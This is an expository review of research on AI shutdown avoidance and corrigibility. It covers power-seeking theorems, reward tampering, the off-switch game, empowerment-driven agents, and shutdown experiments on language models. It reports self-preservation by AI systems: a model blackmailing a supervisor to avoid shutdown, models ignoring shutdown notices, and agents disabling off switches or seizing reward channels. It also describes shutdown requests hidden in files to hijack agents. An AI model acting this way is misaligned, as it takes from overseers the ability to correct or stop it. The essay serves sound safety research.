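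The main theorem generalises this count. If one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another, and the two sets don't overlap with each other or with the remaining outcomes, then the larger set is optimal in at least as many versions as the smaller. Agents that maximise average reward therefore tend not to settle in any one particular state, so they tend to avoid shutdown if it is a state they can't leave. Turner and colleagues give the example of the video game Pac-Man, where an immediate death leads to a single "game over" screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of possible outcomes. A separate proposition holds for every discount factor, but it needs stricter symmetries between the options that two actions leave open.

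The word "power" in the title has an exact meaning. It is the agent's ability to achieve a range of goals from a state $s$:

$$\mathrm{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big].$$

A state's power is the best value the agent can achieve from it, averaged over reward functions. It excludes the reward of the present state, which the agent can no longer influence, and is scaled to stay finite for patient agents. If the reward of each state is a random number between 0 and 1, the off state has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. A state where the agent can either stay or move permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws. Power differs from empowerment, which measures information and does not involve reward.

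Turner and colleagues conclude that agents of this kind would generally stop people from deactivating them if they physically could. Their result covers a great many reward functions, but it applies only to optimal policies in finite, fully observed environments, and the shutdown conclusion applies only to agents that maximise average reward. In AIXI's setting, anything in the past may matter, so the agent never returns to exactly the same situation, and the idea of settling into a final situation does not carry over directly. The theorem also concerns where agents end up, and in some environments, gaining power along the way is a detour for most reward functions.

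The assumption of optimality is the easiest to relax. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), which Turner wrote with Prasad Tadepalli, assumes only that changing some parameter, such as the agent's goal, can change what the agent chooses. For example, a rule that picks option A if the parameter is 1 and option B if it is anything from 2 to 6 meets this condition, but a rule that always picks A does not. In his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner reports that the more power is available, the larger the share of parameter settings that lead to power-seeking.

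Counting all versions equally is harder to defend as a forecast, since designers do not choose reward functions at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that finding a reward function without bad incentives may still be hard. Their theorems only partly support that worry, because they show that shutdown avoidance is the default for an arbitrary reward function but do not measure how much a careful designer can improve on that default.

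### Taking over the source of reward

An agent that protects only its power supply still accepts whatever rewards the principal sends. A more capable agent might try to control those rewards. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022) that an advanced agent has an incentive to do so.

Suppose the principal looks into a room and types 1 if it is clean and 0 if it is dirty. The agent's experience fits both the hypothesis that its goal is a clean room and the hypothesis that its goal is a 1 from the keyboard. Both predict the same rewards as long as the principal types honestly. According to Cohen and colleagues, no observation can refute the hypothesis about the message, because the agent learns about its goal only through messages. The agent may therefore conclude that its goal is a 1 from the keyboard, which would give it a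 reason to take over the keyboard.

AIXI's reward is unambiguous, since it is by definition the number that AIXI receives. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, review arguments that AIXI would seek arbitrary power, including power over people, to control that number. They also describe an agent that, under a formal assumption, eventually learns that nothing it does to the outside world affects its reward.

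An agent can have an incentive to take over the keyboard even without any threat of shutdown. Suppose honest work earns it 0.5 per step on a scale from 0 to 1, so that with a discount factor of 0.9 its future is worth 5. If it can spend two unrewarded steps taking over the keyboard and then give itself 1 at every step, its future is worth $0.81 \times 10 = 8.1$. After the takeover, the principal has a strong reason to shut the agent down, and the agent would lose 10 instead of 5.

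In an article for the online magazine The Decoder, Cohen and his co-authors conclude that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival. This claim is much stronger than the one about ambiguity. It requires that the agent can seize the source of its reward and prevent people from taking it back, and an incentive to do so does not show that it could.

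### Nayebi's impossibility result

Nayebi puts the two incentives, to stay on and to tamper with rewards, into a single proposition. It concerns agents that observe a finite environment only partially and maximise discounted reward, with a discount factor above 0. The environment has three special elements:

- an action OFF, which moves the agent into a permanent state with a reward of 0;
- an action REWIRE, which replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice the highest ordinary reward;
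- a set of catastrophic states that people consider bad but that still bring the agent a positive reward.

The proposition states that no single reward function can satisfy all five formal desiderata of 2015 across all environments with these elements.

The agent with an off button ordinarily earns a reward of at most 1 per step, but rewiring itself might give it 2.1 at every later step. Even if it earns nothing during the step spent on rewiring, its future is then worth $0.9 \times 21 = 18.9$, compared with 10 if it earns the ordinary reward of 1 at every step. It therefore rewires itself, and then has no reason to pursue the goal its designers gave it. In a catastrophic state, the agent earns something by continuing and nothing by choosing OFF, so it continues even after the principal has asked it to stop.

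Much of this result follows directly from the assumptions. If the catastrophic states had negative rewards, the agent would prefer to switch itself off there. Nayebi rules this out by assuming that the reward function is wrong in those states. That seems fair, since a principal who was sure of the reward function would have little need for an off switch. The proposition shows that a scalar reward cannot guarantee corrigibility everywhere, but not how often such an agent would resist in practice. Nayebi proposes splitting the reward into several parts and ranking them.

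### Do the premises hold?

One objection is that staying alive may not be useful for most goals. Clark (2026) reports in *The Veto Variable* that the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow considers an agent with randomly selected desires and finds no reason to think its choices are more likely than not to promote its survival. Gallow does find a bias towards preserving one's desires and keeping options open, but disputes its strength and notes that it depends on how one spreads probability over possible desires.

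Clark replies that no random draw is needed. For any goal that takes time to achieve, a shutdown before then makes success less likely. This is convincing under Clark's conditions, which are that the agent regards its goal as settled and sees nothing to gain from being corrected. Clark concedes, however, that the argument shows only that the agent has an incentive, not how strong it is, and so doesn't predict what the agent will do. The agent with an off button supports this, since it ignores a single risk of 0.05 but acts on one of 0.2.

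Thorstad objects that real agents may have several goals at once, including respect for human preferences. Self-preservation can serve one goal and conflict with the rest, and an existential catastrophe would defeat most goals an agent might have. Clark's partial answer is that a goal of human welfare may rule out harming people, but an agent with that goal could still quietly make people less likely to ever use their power to intervene, since doing so need not harm anyone.

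Thorstad applies a similar objection to a theorem by Elliott Thornley. In Thornley's model, an agent can prevent a shutdown button from being pressed, leave the button alone or press it. Under six assumptions, an agent that prefers what happens if it stays on will reliably prevent the press. One assumption is that the agent cares only about the results, not about whether it tampered with the button. Thorstad doubts this for agents that have been asked to shut down. His dog, for example, drops things it finds in the street when told to, even though it would rather eat them. A request also carries information, because people who urgently want a machine to stop may know of a danger that the machine has overlooked.

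This is a good objection for agents with rich goals, but it does not help much with a pure reward maximiser. Thorstad himself notes that a request also makes the agent expect a press. If a request raises the probability of a press from 0.05 to 0.2, the agent with an off button switches from leaving the button alone to disabling it. The danger people have noticed matters to a pure reward maximiser only if it threatens the agent's reward. An agent unsure what its reward is may respond differently, and the off-switch game models that case.

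The theorems also need a link to agents that learn. Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár tried to supply one in 2023 by assuming that training is equally likely to produce any goal that would have led to optimal behaviour during training. If one of these goals favours shutdown in a new situation, swapping the rewards of the off state and a state the agent could keep returning to gives another goal that fits the training equally well, and a patient agent with that goal avoids shutdown. The more such states there are, the less likely the agent is to accept shutdown. Thorstad finds the equal probabilities implausible, because a system that has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake, even if it has never come across one. He argues that the existing arguments need further assumptions to show that agents that accept shutdown would be difficult to build, but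 he does not claim that advanced agents would accept it.

### Shutdown tests on language models

Experiments with language models avoid some of these assumptions but have other problems. In a 2025 test that Thorstad describes, researchers gave Anthropic's Claude 4 access to fictional emails showing that a supervisor was about to shut it down and was having an affair. The model threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

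Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues published a larger study in 2026 in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. In Thorstad's account, they gave thirteen models a series of mathematics problems and told them partway through that their next request for a problem would trigger a shutdown. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

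The researchers had not told the models in these runs to allow the shutdown. When they added an instruction to comply, resistance fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. A clearer instruction that the shutdown should go ahead even if it interfered with the task left Grok 4 at 67 per cent. Its resistance dropped to 2 per cent only when the instruction took priority over everything else. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a study of how the law should treat the interruption of AI agents, adds that models resisted more often when the instruction was in the developer's standing instructions than in the user's message.

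A team at Google DeepMind later repeated the test with three leading models. According to Thorstad, resistance disappeared when the strengthened instructions also told the models how to comply, by continuing to request problems. It also disappeared when the models learned that they were being shut down so they could be wiped and replaced with a more capable system.

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) uses recordings of programming work rather than a single invented task. It inserts a shutdown request into each recording and records how a model responds. The model can stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse, or first check a digital signature that shows whether the request comes from its trusted operator. Seven models each faced six kinds of request at ten points in each of 150 tasks, 50 from each of three collections, for a total of 63,000 tests. Models rarely failed to comply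 overall: the failure rate was 0.8 per cent on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2, which tests command-line work, and 1.4 per cent on SWE-chat, a set of recorded sessions with real developers.

In a smaller set of runs, Biyani and colleagues removed the signature check and everything that identified a trusted operator. They also hid shutdown requests in files and query results that the models read during their work. The right response to these hidden requests is to carry on working. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench 2.

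| Model | Did not comply, with signature check | Did not comply, without it | Stopped for a hidden request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

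The last column shows that a low rate of resistance can be a bad sign. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed nearly every genuine request, but it also stopped for most of the hidden ones, so anyone able to insert text into its files could have halted it. Fable 5 ignored almost all the hidden requests, but without a way to check the source, it also failed to obey nearly a quarter of the genuine ones.

### Reward or an unfinished task

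These results are weak evidence that language models maximise reward. Models receive rewards during training, but none of the tests gave them a reward that a shutdown would have ended. Training may have left them with a habit of finishing tasks, which could lead them to ignore a shutdown request without calculating anything about their future.

The effect of explanations is evidence against reward maximisation. An agent that wanted to keep earning reward would lose just as much from a shutdown after being told how to comply. Being told that it was about to be wiped and replaced should, if anything, have given it more reason to resist. Resistance disappeared in both cases, which suggests that the three models DeepMind tested were mostly unsure which instruction to follow. Grok 4's behaviour in the original study is harder to explain this way, because it still resisted in about two thirds of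 runs or more under two fairly clear instructions.

ShutdownMod also reports the reasons models gave for not complying. On Terminal-Bench 2, the model called the request suspicious in 38.6 per cent of non-compliant responses and put the task first in 22.0 per cent. Doubt about the source cannot be the whole explanation, because on SWE-chat 60.8 per cent of the failures came after the model had checked the signature and found it valid. In one case, Kimi K3 confirmed that a request was genuine but postponed the shutdown, saying it had not yet submitted its finished work. Another language model sorted the stated reasons into categories, and Biyani and colleagues caution that these categories do not establish a model's underlying motivation.

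The timing of the requests also does not show whether failures come from a habit of finishing tasks or from a discounted reward for completing them. On SWE-bench Verified, the failure rate rose from 0.3 per cent for requests near the start of a recording to 1.2 per cent for those near the end, which either could explain. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth about 0.35 when it is ten steps away and 0.9 when it is one step away, so an interruption loses more discounted reward as the end approaches. On Terminal-Bench 2, the failure rate peaked around the middle and then fell, largely because models questioned the request less often later. A better test would keep the instructions the same and vary how much reward is lost in a shutdown. ShutdownMod varies the wording and timing of the request, but not the reward lost.

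*The Law of Stop* points out that models in such experiments often suspect a test, and that nobody knows how often they resist in ordinary use. Biyani and colleagues tried to make their tests harder to recognise, and asked two other language models to estimate the probability that each transcript came from an evaluation. The estimates averaged 0.79 for SWE-chat, close to the 0.81 for transcripts of real use, but about 0.95 or higher for the two benchmarks.

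The theory is mainly about agents preventing the shutdown request, which ShutdownMod does not test. Its request always arrives, so a model that would manipulate its operator into never sending one could still count as fully compliant. ShutdownMod also covers only goals that a model receives with its task, although Biyani and colleagues suspect that a model might resist more strongly when pursuing a harmful goal acquired in training.

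## Whether uncertainty about the reward makes an agent defer

A pure reward maximiser counts a press of the off button as lost reward, regardless of why the principal pressed it. A group at Berkeley that included Stuart Russell proposed an agent that tries to do what is best for a human without knowing exactly what that is. Such an agent could take a press as a sign that it was about to make a mistake, and would then have a reason to keep the button working.

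### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, model this idea as a game between a human and a robot. The robot is considering an action that would give the human a utility of $U_a$. The human knows this number, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first and has three options:

- act at once, bypassing the human, which yields $U_a$;
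- switch itself off, which yields 0;
- propose the action and wait, after which the human either allows it, which yields $U_a$, or switches the robot off, which yields 0.

In every case the robot's payoff is the human's utility. Suppose an action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of $6-4=2$, and switching off has a value of 0. A human who never errs allows the action if it is good and stops it if it is bad. Waiting for the human's decision therefore has an expected value of $0.6\times10+0.4\times0=6$, so the robot waits.

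With a faultless human, the advantage of waiting over the next best option is

$$\Delta=\min\{\mathbb{E}[U_a\mid U_a>0]\,P(U_a>0),\ \mathbb{E}[-U_a\mid U_a<0]\,P(U_a<0)\}.$$

Here the gain from waiting is the smaller of 6 and 4. Neither term can be negative, so the robot never loses by waiting. It gains if it thinks the action could turn out either way, and is indifferent if it is completely certain. Even a robot that is 99 per cent sure the action is good gets 9.9 from waiting and 9.8 from acting.

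Waiting is worthwhile because the robot gets information about the sign of $U_a$ from the human's answer and loses nothing by getting it. A press of the off switch that was unrelated to $U_a$ would not make waiting worthwhile. For example, if lightning disabled the waiting robot half the time, waiting would be worth 1 and the robot would act immediately.

The off-switch game is a simple assistance game, in which a human and a robot share a utility function that only the human knows. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, list three principles behind such games: the robot's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it is initially uncertain what they are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. The off-switch result also requires that the robot's uncertainty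 be well specified, meaning that its hypotheses include the truth and its probabilities are sound, and that the human know something relevant that the robot does not. The game also lasts a single round, and asking the human carries no penalty.

### Fallible humans

If the human gives the wrong answer with probability $e$, waiting is worth $6(1-e)-4e=6-10e$, which is better than acting only if $e$ is below 0.4. More generally, suppose the action is worth +10 if good and −10 if bad, and the robot thinks it is good with probability $p$ of at least one half. The robot then waits if $e<1-p$. Since $1-p$ is the chance that the robot's best guess is wrong, the robot defers only to a human who errs less often than it would.

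Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this consequence. A self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. For adults they assume a milder fallibility, in which people mostly err when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about $U_a$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the advantage of waiting becomes

$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U_a)]-|\mu|\,P(C).$$

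Here $\pi(U_a)$ is the probability that the human allows the action, $\pi'$ is how steeply that probability rises with $U_a$, and $C$ is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would lose if the overruling were random. Making $\sigma$ very large might secure deference, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that a robot with more doubt than the evidence warrants is less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

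Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, drop the assumption of a normal distribution and show that the robot's choice depends only on five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value if good and if bad, and the human's reliability in each case. If the human stops a good action with probability $e_+$ and allows a bad one with probability $e_-$, waiting in the example is worth $6(1-e_+)-4e_-$. (The theorem as printed has the human's reliability where $e_-$ belongs, but its proof has the right term.) The robot defers to a human who never stops a good action as long as they catch even a few bad ones, but it won't defer to a human who never allows a bad action if they stop more than two thirds of the good ones. This is awkward for a principal who fears a catastrophe and so would want to err on the side of stopping.

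Benavoli and colleagues object that an irrational human in this model picks the worst option on purpose, and that the robot never learns anybody's preferences. In their version, the human first states some preferences, and the robot estimates the human's utility function from them before it decides. They prove that a robot with a fully rational human stays under supervision. If the human's rationality is limited, the robot stays under supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about the human's utility. This condition is necessary but not sufficient, and standard neural networks fail to meet it because they output a single best estimate. They add that the usual way of training language models on human preferences makes people look less rational than they are, because annotators have to pick one of two answers even when they cannot compare them, and may pick the other one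 next time.

### Doubt about the wrong things

A robot that is uncertain about the reward may still not defer if none of its hypotheses makes the human right to stop it. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives an example. A parameter $\theta$, equally likely to be 0 or 1, describes what the human wants. One action is worth $2-52\theta$ to the human, which is either 2 or −50, and the alternative is always worth 1. With probability 0.1, a programmer's sign error makes the robot value the first action at $2+52\theta$. The robot still does not know $\theta$, but it prefers the first action either way, because 2 and 54 are both more than 1. It takes that action whatever the human recommends and ignores a later instruction to shut down. The error leads to the −50 outcome in 5 per cent of all cases, which lowers the human's expected reward by 2.5, while the human can never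 gain more than 2.

If the designers instead hard-code the robot to obey the shutdown command, the human can get an average utility of 0.9 by recommending the safe action and shutting down any robot that takes the other one. But if a faulty robot can avoid the situations in which the command works, it will, and the human's expected utility becomes negative again.

Smitha Milli and colleagues suggested a test for such faults in 2017. The robot obeys orders for a trial period, and keeps obeying afterwards if its model predicted those orders poorly. Carey's counterexample is a robot that cannot tell two actions apart and always performs the worse one. If the human orders the better action every time, the robot's predictions look perfect, so it passes the trial and then performs the worse action indefinitely, which means it never shuts down if shutting down is the better action.

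*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) frames the dispute as whether deference through uncertainty is a feature or a bug. Milli and colleagues proved that a robot with correct beliefs does the human no harm on average by departing from orders. Carey accepts the theorem but doubts that the robot's beliefs will be correct when it matters, because people need an off switch mainly when something else has already gone wrong. Carey would rather have shutdown depend on a small module that engineers can verify than on a flawless prior and reward function. That seems right for any system people might build, although a module alone gives the robot no reason to leave it in place.

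### Facts that only one side knows

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that a robot can fail to wait when each side sees only part of the situation, even if the human is rational and the beliefs are correct. In the paper's main example, an assistant has some code meant to delete files on the human's computer. The human knows which version of the operating system is running, and the assistant knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

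| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human has to decide without knowing the type of code. The human's best rule is then to let the code run only on version 2.0, which yields $(-1+5)/4=1$ on average. The pair does better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. A human who is asked can then infer that the code is modern. The human's average payoff rises to $(3-1+5)/4=7/4$, even though the assistant bypasses the human half the time.

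Always waiting is optimal for the assistant if the human sees everything the assistant sees, and the assistant never needs to wait if it sees everything the human sees. Between these cases, Garber and colleagues find no simple trend. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always waits when the human sees only the first digit of the version number, but runs one type of code without asking when the human sees the whole number. Letting the assistant send a single extra message can also change its best policy from always waiting to hardly ever waiting. Always waiting is optimal again if the assistant can report everything it has observed, but this may be hard for a system that takes in far more than a person can read. Nayebi's single-round game is a version of this game.

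### Agents that avoid information

The argument for waiting also assumes that the robot values information. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, traces this assumption to a theorem by I. J. Good, which says that free information never makes a decision worse in expectation. The theorem holds for agents that maximise expected utility and are certain that they will update by Bayes' rule. Some alternative theories of rational choice give extra weight to the worst case, and an agent that follows one may refuse free information because it might be misleading. A real machine also cannot be certain that it will update by Bayes' rule, because exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable and hardware can fail. Neth points out that even the slightest doubt about this makes it rational to refuse information in some situation.

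"Some situation" may be far from an off switch, so this part of the argument shows a gap in the guarantee without showing that the gap matters much. The argument applies to anything that approximates AIXI, but not to AIXI itself, which maximises expected reward and updates exactly.

Neth's second point, that the robot may misunderstand the human's answer, matters more in practice. A robot, Rob, is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice, and thinks her utility is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 90. Booking without asking has an expected value of 40, and asking first has one of 40.5 if Rob understands her perfectly. If Rob mishears "yes" as "no" or the reverse with probability $e$, the value of asking falls to $40.5-41e$, so he stops asking once $e$ exceeds about 1.2 per cent. The mathematics is the same as for human error, but this can happen even if Alice makes no mistakes.

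### How badly it fails

Freedman and Gleave (2022) are sympathetic to assistance games (CIRL is an older name), but in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* they test how much the result depends on its assumptions. They first let the game run for 100 rounds, with one action worth −1 and another worth +1. The robot proposes the bad action, and the human tells it to shut down. The robot pauses instead and proposes the other action in the next round, since it could still earn up to 99. They repair this by letting the human also answer "wait". If the human still orders a shutdown, that implies no other action is worth trying, so the robot has no reason to stay on.

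Another repair is for the robot to ask about small steps, because people judge long plans badly, but then it has to ask often. A household robot that seeks approval before touching each couch cushion is no help. If each question carries a penalty, the best robot asks only when the answer is worth more than the penalty. In the example with +10 and −10, asking is worth up to 4 when the robot is 60 per cent sure and only 0.1 when it is 99 per cent sure.

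Freedman and Gleave argue that the failures they find are mostly mild, because their disobedient robots tend to pause or look for more information and are unlikely to go ahead with the plan the human rejected. Gleave adds that any method fails if someone implements it wrongly, and that as far as he knows the framework's inventors never claimed it would survive Carey's errors. This is a fair defence of assistance games as a research goal. But the robots that fail mildly all have a correct model of the human, whereas Carey's robot carries out the very plan it was told to abandon.

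### AIXI in the off-switch game

AIXI knows what counts as reward and is uncertain only about the world, so it does not know which actions will bring reward. Rob, however, may be uncertain about the goal, since he could know everything about the hotel and still not know whether Alice would like it.

Deference does not strictly require uncertainty about the goal. In the file-deletion example, the human knows a fact about a computer, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot that knew the human's utility function perfectly could still choose disastrously because it lacked some fact. The essential assumption is that the robot's payoff is the human's utility, and that assumption fails for AIXI.

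Suppose a sensor gives AIXI a reward of 10 for completing the action, whether the action is worth +10 or −10 to the human. A faultless human still stops it with probability 0.4, so acting at once is worth 10 to AIXI and waiting is worth only 6. AIXI may understand that the human presses the button because the action would be harmful, but this knowledge only helps it predict the press.

If the human instead supplies the reward honestly, as +10 or −10, AIXI faces the original values of 2, 0 and 6, and it waits. It would stop waiting if it could take over the reward channel and give itself 10, since the human's opinion of the takeover would not affect the reward that follows. AIXI also gains nothing from a human's warning when no reward is lower than the value of being off. For example, if a good outcome brings 1, while a bad outcome and shutdown both bring 0, acting is worth 0.6 and waiting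 is worth $0.6(1-e_+)$. Waiting is then never better than acting, and it is worse if the human sometimes stops a good action.

To defer for the right reason, AIXI would have to treat rewards, words and button presses as evidence about the human's utility function, which it never observes. Its mixture would have to cover possible utility functions as well as possible environments. The designers would also have to specify how human behaviour depends on human utility. Without an assumption about this, the agent could not identify the utility function, just as the cleaning agent cannot tell whether its goal is a tidy room or a 1 from the keyboard. If the assumption is wrong, Carey's objection applies.

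### What learning does to deference

If the designers succeed, the agent learns about the human's preferences from everything the human does, and its tolerance for human error, $1-p$, shrinks as it learns. When it is 60 per cent sure of an action, it defers to anyone who is wrong less than 40 per cent of the time. When it is 99.9 per cent sure, it defers only to someone who is wrong less than once in a thousand decisions. An agent that has learned all it can from people has no further reason to consult them, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and others call the problem of fully updated deference.

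Gleave suggests that this may be acceptable if the agent has learned the preferences correctly. But if it has wrongly become convinced that somebody loves vanilla ice cream, it may dismiss their request for chocolate as the result of a bias. Learning could therefore make a misspecified agent more dangerous, because it becomes more confident in its mistaken belief and gives less weight to objections.

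An agent may stop deferring well before its uncertainty is gone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that the human is the only source of information in their game, and that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, investigate, and then decide. Suppose the robot's own research would give the wrong answer with probability 0.05, while the human errs with probability 0.1. Disabling the switch and investigating is worth $6-0.5=5.5$, and waiting for the human is worth 5. The robot therefore disables the switch, even though it is as uncertain as it was at the start. An agent that expects to improve itself has particular reason to expect its own research to be more reliable than the human.

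An agent's doubts about its own competence can also support deference. Even if it knows exactly what people want, it may still want them to be able to stop it in case it has made a mistake in pursuing that goal. Clark's argument for resistance does not cover such an agent. Self-improvement probably reduces this doubt too, although an agent that has just rewritten its own code may have new reasons to want someone to check the result.

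## Empowerment as a drive, and what it implies for shutdown

The agents discussed so far resist or accept shutdown because of how it affects a reward or a human's utility. An agent driven purely by empowerment instead prefers situations in which its actions can greatly affect what it later observes, however it uses that influence. An agent that is off has no such influence, so this drive seems to give it a more direct reason to resist shutdown than reward does.

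### Counting distinguishable outcomes

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed the measure in 2005, as a drive that could guide an organism or a robot without a specific task. Salge and colleagues illustrate the idea with a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even when they have no bottle to open, because it is useful to be prepared. Formally, the empowerment of an agent in situation $s$ is

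$$\mathfrak{E}(s)=\max_{p(a)} I(A;S'\mid s),$$

where $A$ is the agent's next action or sequence of actions, $S'$ is what its sensors show afterwards, and $p(a)$ is a way of choosing actions at random. Engineers know this maximum as the capacity of a channel, here one that runs from the agent's actions to its sensors. To turn the measure into a drive, the designer has the agent move towards situations with high empowerment. The simplest version looks one action ahead and picks the action with the highest expected empowerment afterwards.

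If each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different observations the agent can bring about. For example, an agent on a grid might sense only its position and have five moves: north, south, east, west and staying put. In an open cell, these lead to five different cells, so its empowerment is $\log_2 5 = 2.32$ bits. In a corner, two of the moves run into walls and have the same result as staying put, which leaves three outcomes and $\log_2 3 = 1.58$ bits. Once the agent is off, every choice has the same result, and *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) notes that empowerment is then zero.

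An agent's empowerment depends as much on its sensors as on its actions. Salge and colleagues describe a grid with a box that the agent can push. If the agent can't sense the box, being near it adds no empowerment, because the agent can't tell the result of pushing it from the result of leaving it. If the agent can sense the box, its empowerment is highest nearby. According to *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), the choice of sensor determines which parts of the world the agent seeks to control. A designer can therefore limit what the agent seeks to control by limiting what it senses, but the agent still has a reason to stay on, since shutdown would end its control over whatever it still senses.

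### What an override costs

Now suppose that a human overrides the agent with probability 0.2 and moves it to a cell of the human's choosing, and that the agent can see when this has happened. The agent's observation identifies its action exactly unless there is an override, in which case it gives no information about the action. Its empowerment therefore falls to $0.8 \times 2.32 = 1.86$ bits, and disabling the override would restore the other 0.46 bits. This loss doesn't depend on any reward or on whether the human moves the agent somewhere better.

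The reward-driven agent had to give up one step's reward to disable its off button, so it tolerated a single risk of shutdown below 1/9. An empowerment-driven agent may give up nothing. Suppose a step north breaks the wire that carries the override. The agent could have made any other move at that moment, so its empowerment during that step is no lower. In an open field, it therefore does better to break the wire, however small the risk of an override.

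Adding a separate action for cutting the wire, with a visible result, changes this slightly. The agent now has six possible outcomes instead of five while the wire is whole, and five again once it cuts the wire. An agent that looks one step ahead then leaves the wire alone if the risk of an override is below about 10 per cent, because $0.9 \times \log_2 6$ is just above $\log_2 5$. It does so only to keep the option of cutting the wire later, so this gives the principal little reassurance.

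How much the agent gains by preventing interference also depends on what the interference looks like from its side:

| What the human does | Empowerment in an open cell | Gain from preventing it |
|---|---|---|
| Always blocks the same move, and the agent sees the block | 2.32 bits | 0 |
| Always blocks the same move, without any sign | 2.00 bits | 0.32 bits |
| Overrides one move in five, and the agent sees the override | 1.86 bits | 0.46 bits |
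| Replaces one move in five with a random one, without any sign | 1.37 bits | 0.95 bits |
| Switches the agent off | 0 bits | 2.32 bits |

A visible block does not reduce the agent's empowerment, because being blocked is as distinct an outcome as reaching a new cell. A principal who wants such an agent to tolerate correction should therefore make correction predictable and visible, though neither helps with shutdown. The fourth row also describes a faulty wheel that sends the agent in a random direction one time in five. An agent driven by empowerment does not distinguish correction from malfunction, so it has the same reason to shut out the human as to repair the wheel.

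By contrast, replacing the agent's policy does not change its empowerment in its present cell, which remains at 2.32 bits as long as its sensors and motors stay the same. Empowerment is a maximum over all ways of choosing actions, so it does not depend on which policy the agent follows. An agent that looks only one step ahead would therefore not resist retraining as such. An agent that adds up its empowerment over the long run might, since the new policy could move it into a corner, where its empowerment is lower, and keep it there.

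### A bound that a machine can learn

Exact calculation soon becomes impractical. The standard method, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, has to consider every sequence of actions, and five moves over ten steps already make nearly ten million sequences. Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, use a lower bound instead. Mutual information is symmetric, so one can also ask how much the outcome reveals about the action:

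$$I(A;S'\mid s)=H(A\mid s)-H(A\mid S',s).$$

The last term requires the true probability of each action given the outcome, which the agent doesn't know. It can, however, learn a guess $q(a\mid s',s)$. On average, no guess gives the actual action a higher log-probability than the true distribution does. Replacing the true distribution with the guess can therefore only lower the result:

$$I(A;S'\mid s)\;\ge\; H(A\mid s)+\mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 q(A\mid S',s)\big].$$

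The first term measures how varied the agent's actions are. The second is zero if the guess always identifies the right action with certainty and negative otherwise, so it penalises variety among actions whose effects can't be told apart. Maximising the right-hand side over both the guess and the way of choosing actions gives variational empowerment.

If the agent with a visible 20 per cent override chooses its five moves equally often, the first term is 2.32 bits. A perfect guesser gives the right move a probability of 1 when there was no override and 1/5 when there was one, so the second term is $0.2 \times \log_2 \tfrac15 = -0.46$. The bound is then 1.86 bits, which is the exact empowerment. If a poorly trained guesser gives the right move a probability of only 1/2 when there was no override, the second term is −1.26 and the bound drops to 1.06 bits. A guesser that gives the right move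 a very low probability can push the bound below zero, although empowerment itself is never negative.

An agent's variational empowerment can therefore rise because the agent has gained control or because its guesses have improved. Better guesses alone do not give it more influence over the world or its principal.

Mohamed and Rezende alternate between training one neural network to make the guess and another to propose actions. The expectation in the bound can be estimated using only samples of what happened, so the agent does not need a model of its environment. In small static worlds with at most 400 states, empowerment is highest in the same places whether it is estimated with the bound or calculated exactly.

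They then placed agents in worlds with moving dangers and no external reward. In one, lava flowed through a maze, and the agent stopped it by building a wall across a corridor. In another, the agent learned to escape a predator. Lava reset the agent and the predator sent it to a random new location, so neither would have switched it off. After a random reset, the agent's position depends little on what it did before, so being caught works rather like an override. These were small simulations without humans, but they show that the drive can produce self-protection without a reward for surviving.

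### Curiosity, power and reward

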